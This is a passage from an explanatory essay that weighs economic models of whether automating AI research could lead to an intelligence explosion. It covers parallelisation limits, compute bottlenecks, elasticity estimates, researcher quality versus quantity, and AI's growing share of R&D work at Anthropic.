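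The formula puts no upper limit on how much a company can speed up research at any moment. With a λ of 0.7, a trillion times more researchers would make progress about 250 million times as fast. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objected to this in July 2026 in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gave the example of a robot factory trying to raise its productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

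Some of those steps must happen in order, so Amdahl's law applies. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful things to do, and they would have to avoid repeating work, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. Trammell argued that existing technology limits how many researchers can do this at once. Beyond that limit, more researchers add nothing until someone develops better ways to divide and recombine the work, which he called parallelisation technology. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many changes to the factory at the same time.

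He set out the full model in a paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, and described three possible outcomes of automating research:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual model still applies, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.
- If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, but faster than research gets harder, progress still accelerates, only less quickly.
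- If the ceiling rises just fast enough to keep growth steady, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

A simplified version shows how sensitive the result is. In it, λ is again 0.7, β is again 0.5, and there are already more AI researchers than the ceiling allows. Each time software efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, but the number who can do useful work rises only as the ceiling rises.

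| Growth in the ceiling each time software doubles | Length of the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 87% |
| 1.8 times | 94% |
| 1.64 times | 100% |
| 1.4 times | 112% |

Every row has *r* = 1.4, so the usual formula predicts the same acceleration in each. But whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ceiling.

Trammell thought this had rarely mattered in the past, because the number of researchers grew slowly enough for better methods to keep up. He still expected automated research to produce a technological explosion. He thought switching from people to AIs might raise the ceiling a great deal at first, because copies of an AI may be much easier to coordinate. The existing evidence doesn't show where the ceiling would then be, since Kim and colleagues tested groups of at most nine agents.

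To measure it, Trammell proposed giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. One suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that number. A short time limit and a shared starting point would help separate the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find. He also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT to see which ones people could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

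The ceiling estimated from NanoGPT might be too high, because NanoGPT is quick to train. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Agents could improve a small model many times while a company waited for one large run to finish.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Chips are another possible limit, because researchers need them to test ideas. If the supply of chips doesn't grow, how much adding researchers would help depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

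Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. In that case, adding AI researchers without adding chips can't produce accelerating progress unless ideas also get easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce accelerating progress too.

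Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data covered 27 combinations of company and year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how far the companies shifted towards more compute per employee.

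They got two conflicting estimates of σ, depending on how they measured compute. When they counted it in ordinary units, σ was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can easily replace compute. When they counted how many experiments it could run at the scale of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. Those models had grown so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute got cheaper. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

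Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the company's training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second estimate therefore treats the number of large experiments a company could run as constant, and they warned that this could make it badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the wages, and their staff numbers included people who did no research.

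The forecast depends heavily on the value of σ. According to the essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster if σ were about 0.83. If the formula weights both inputs equally, the exact limit is 32, and it falls to 2 when σ is 0.5.

Ho and Whitfill also considered the case between substitutes and complements, where σ is 1. Adding researchers then always helps, but the benefit is limited by their share of research spending. They guessed that companies spend about two-thirds of their research budget on compute and one-third on people. This divides the effective value of *r* by three, which lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6. All of their central estimates then fall below 1.

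Small experiments could relax the limit if they predict what will happen in large ones. A company that can learn what it needs from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu showed that a fixed reduction in size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the number of experiments rises once and then stops growing. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

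Chan and colleagues reviewed this evidence in September 2026. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They concluded that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but found the evidence on compute mixed. They had no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, or measurements of which research tasks would be hardest to automate.

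A shortage of data could also limit progress. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but in biology new data may depend on slower laboratory work. The team judged an explosion possible and called on companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

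### Better researchers instead of more

Most of these calculations treat better software as equivalent to more researchers. But developers often use a software improvement to build a more capable model instead of running more copies of an old one. Ho and Whitfill noted that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

According to Davidson and Houlden, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that a millionfold gain in effective compute would allow 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and with significantly greater ability. If these improvements were spread evenly, each tenfold gain in effective compute would give about 3.2 times as many copies and 1.26 times the speed, with the rest going into ability.

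Duplicated work reduces only the gain from extra copies. With a λ of 0.7, 3.2 times as many copies would speed up research about 2.2 times. Thinking 1.26 times faster would raise the speedup to about 2.8 times, if experiments don't hold the researchers back. The total effect of a tenfold gain in compute then depends on how much the better quality adds.

Greenblatt measured quality by rank within a profession, so moving from the thousandth best researcher in the world to the best is a thousandfold improvement. He guessed that a millionfold gain in compute would improve rank 100-million-fold. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the typical technical employee at a leading AI company ranks about thousandth in the world. If so, the new AIs would be ahead of the best human by nearly three times as much as the best human is ahead of that employee. There is no data on researchers that far above the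 human range, so nobody can check how much faster they would work.

The standard model can include a researcher's quality by converting it into an equivalent number of ordinary researchers. If each researcher is worth three from the level just below, then a researcher six levels above ordinary is worth 729 ordinary ones. This conversion may fail for large differences in quality even if it works for small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

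Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of which a project needs. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much useful work it does on them with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AIs finish their own tasks very quickly and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. Progress can keep accelerating only if both improve fast enough, so the model has two versions of *r*, and both must be above 1.

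He estimated the returns for capability from the growth of METR's time horizon. He assumed that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gave an *r* of 3.45. For efficiency, he compared a roughly 2.5-fold yearly improvement on fixed tasks with a 2.4-fold yearly growth in research staff, and got an *r* of only 1.07. Both estimates have 95 per cent intervals that include values well below 1.

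Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that seemed plausible. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, though he stressed that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest progress did.

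This suggests that the supply of AI labour could still be the main constraint, even in a model that accounts for better researchers. But Tadepalli counted only new kinds of work as capability. He counted doing an existing task better as efficiency, so in his model one brilliant solution equals enough adequate ones. The model therefore can't show whether a very intelligent AI would find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers could. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. That need would make an explosion less likely if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate were right.

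It isn't clear whether a better measure of quality would raise or lower *r*. If a genius can do work that no crowd can, a smarter model adds more to research effort than the standard formula assumes, and the true *r* is higher. But *r* also depends on how fast the technology improves, and Ho and Whitfill argued that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency. In that case, measuring progress by intelligence would give a lower *r*.

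### What has happened inside AI companies

Developers have already started giving AI more of their research work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. To calculate these shares, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it took.

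Progress across the industry has not doubled in speed over the same period. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen only slightly faster than its trend. Chan and colleagues also judged that the productivity gains from automation were still too small to start an intelligence explosion, though they were probably getting closer to that point.

This is weak evidence that more AI researchers would bring little benefit. If AI had done 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. Help with the remaining tasks could raise the pace further, while time spent checking the AI's work could lower it.

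The index may also lag behind changes in research, because much of the work on a model released in September happened months earlier, when AI was doing less of it. The share of research work that AI does at Anthropic may not be typical of other companies. The index also includes the effect of growing compute, so if that growth had slowed, software progress could have sped up while the overall trend stayed steady.

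The share of work that AI completes also doesn't show how much each extra agent contributes. Estimating λ would require comparing the project with the same project run by fewer agents, using the same model and the same compute for experiments.
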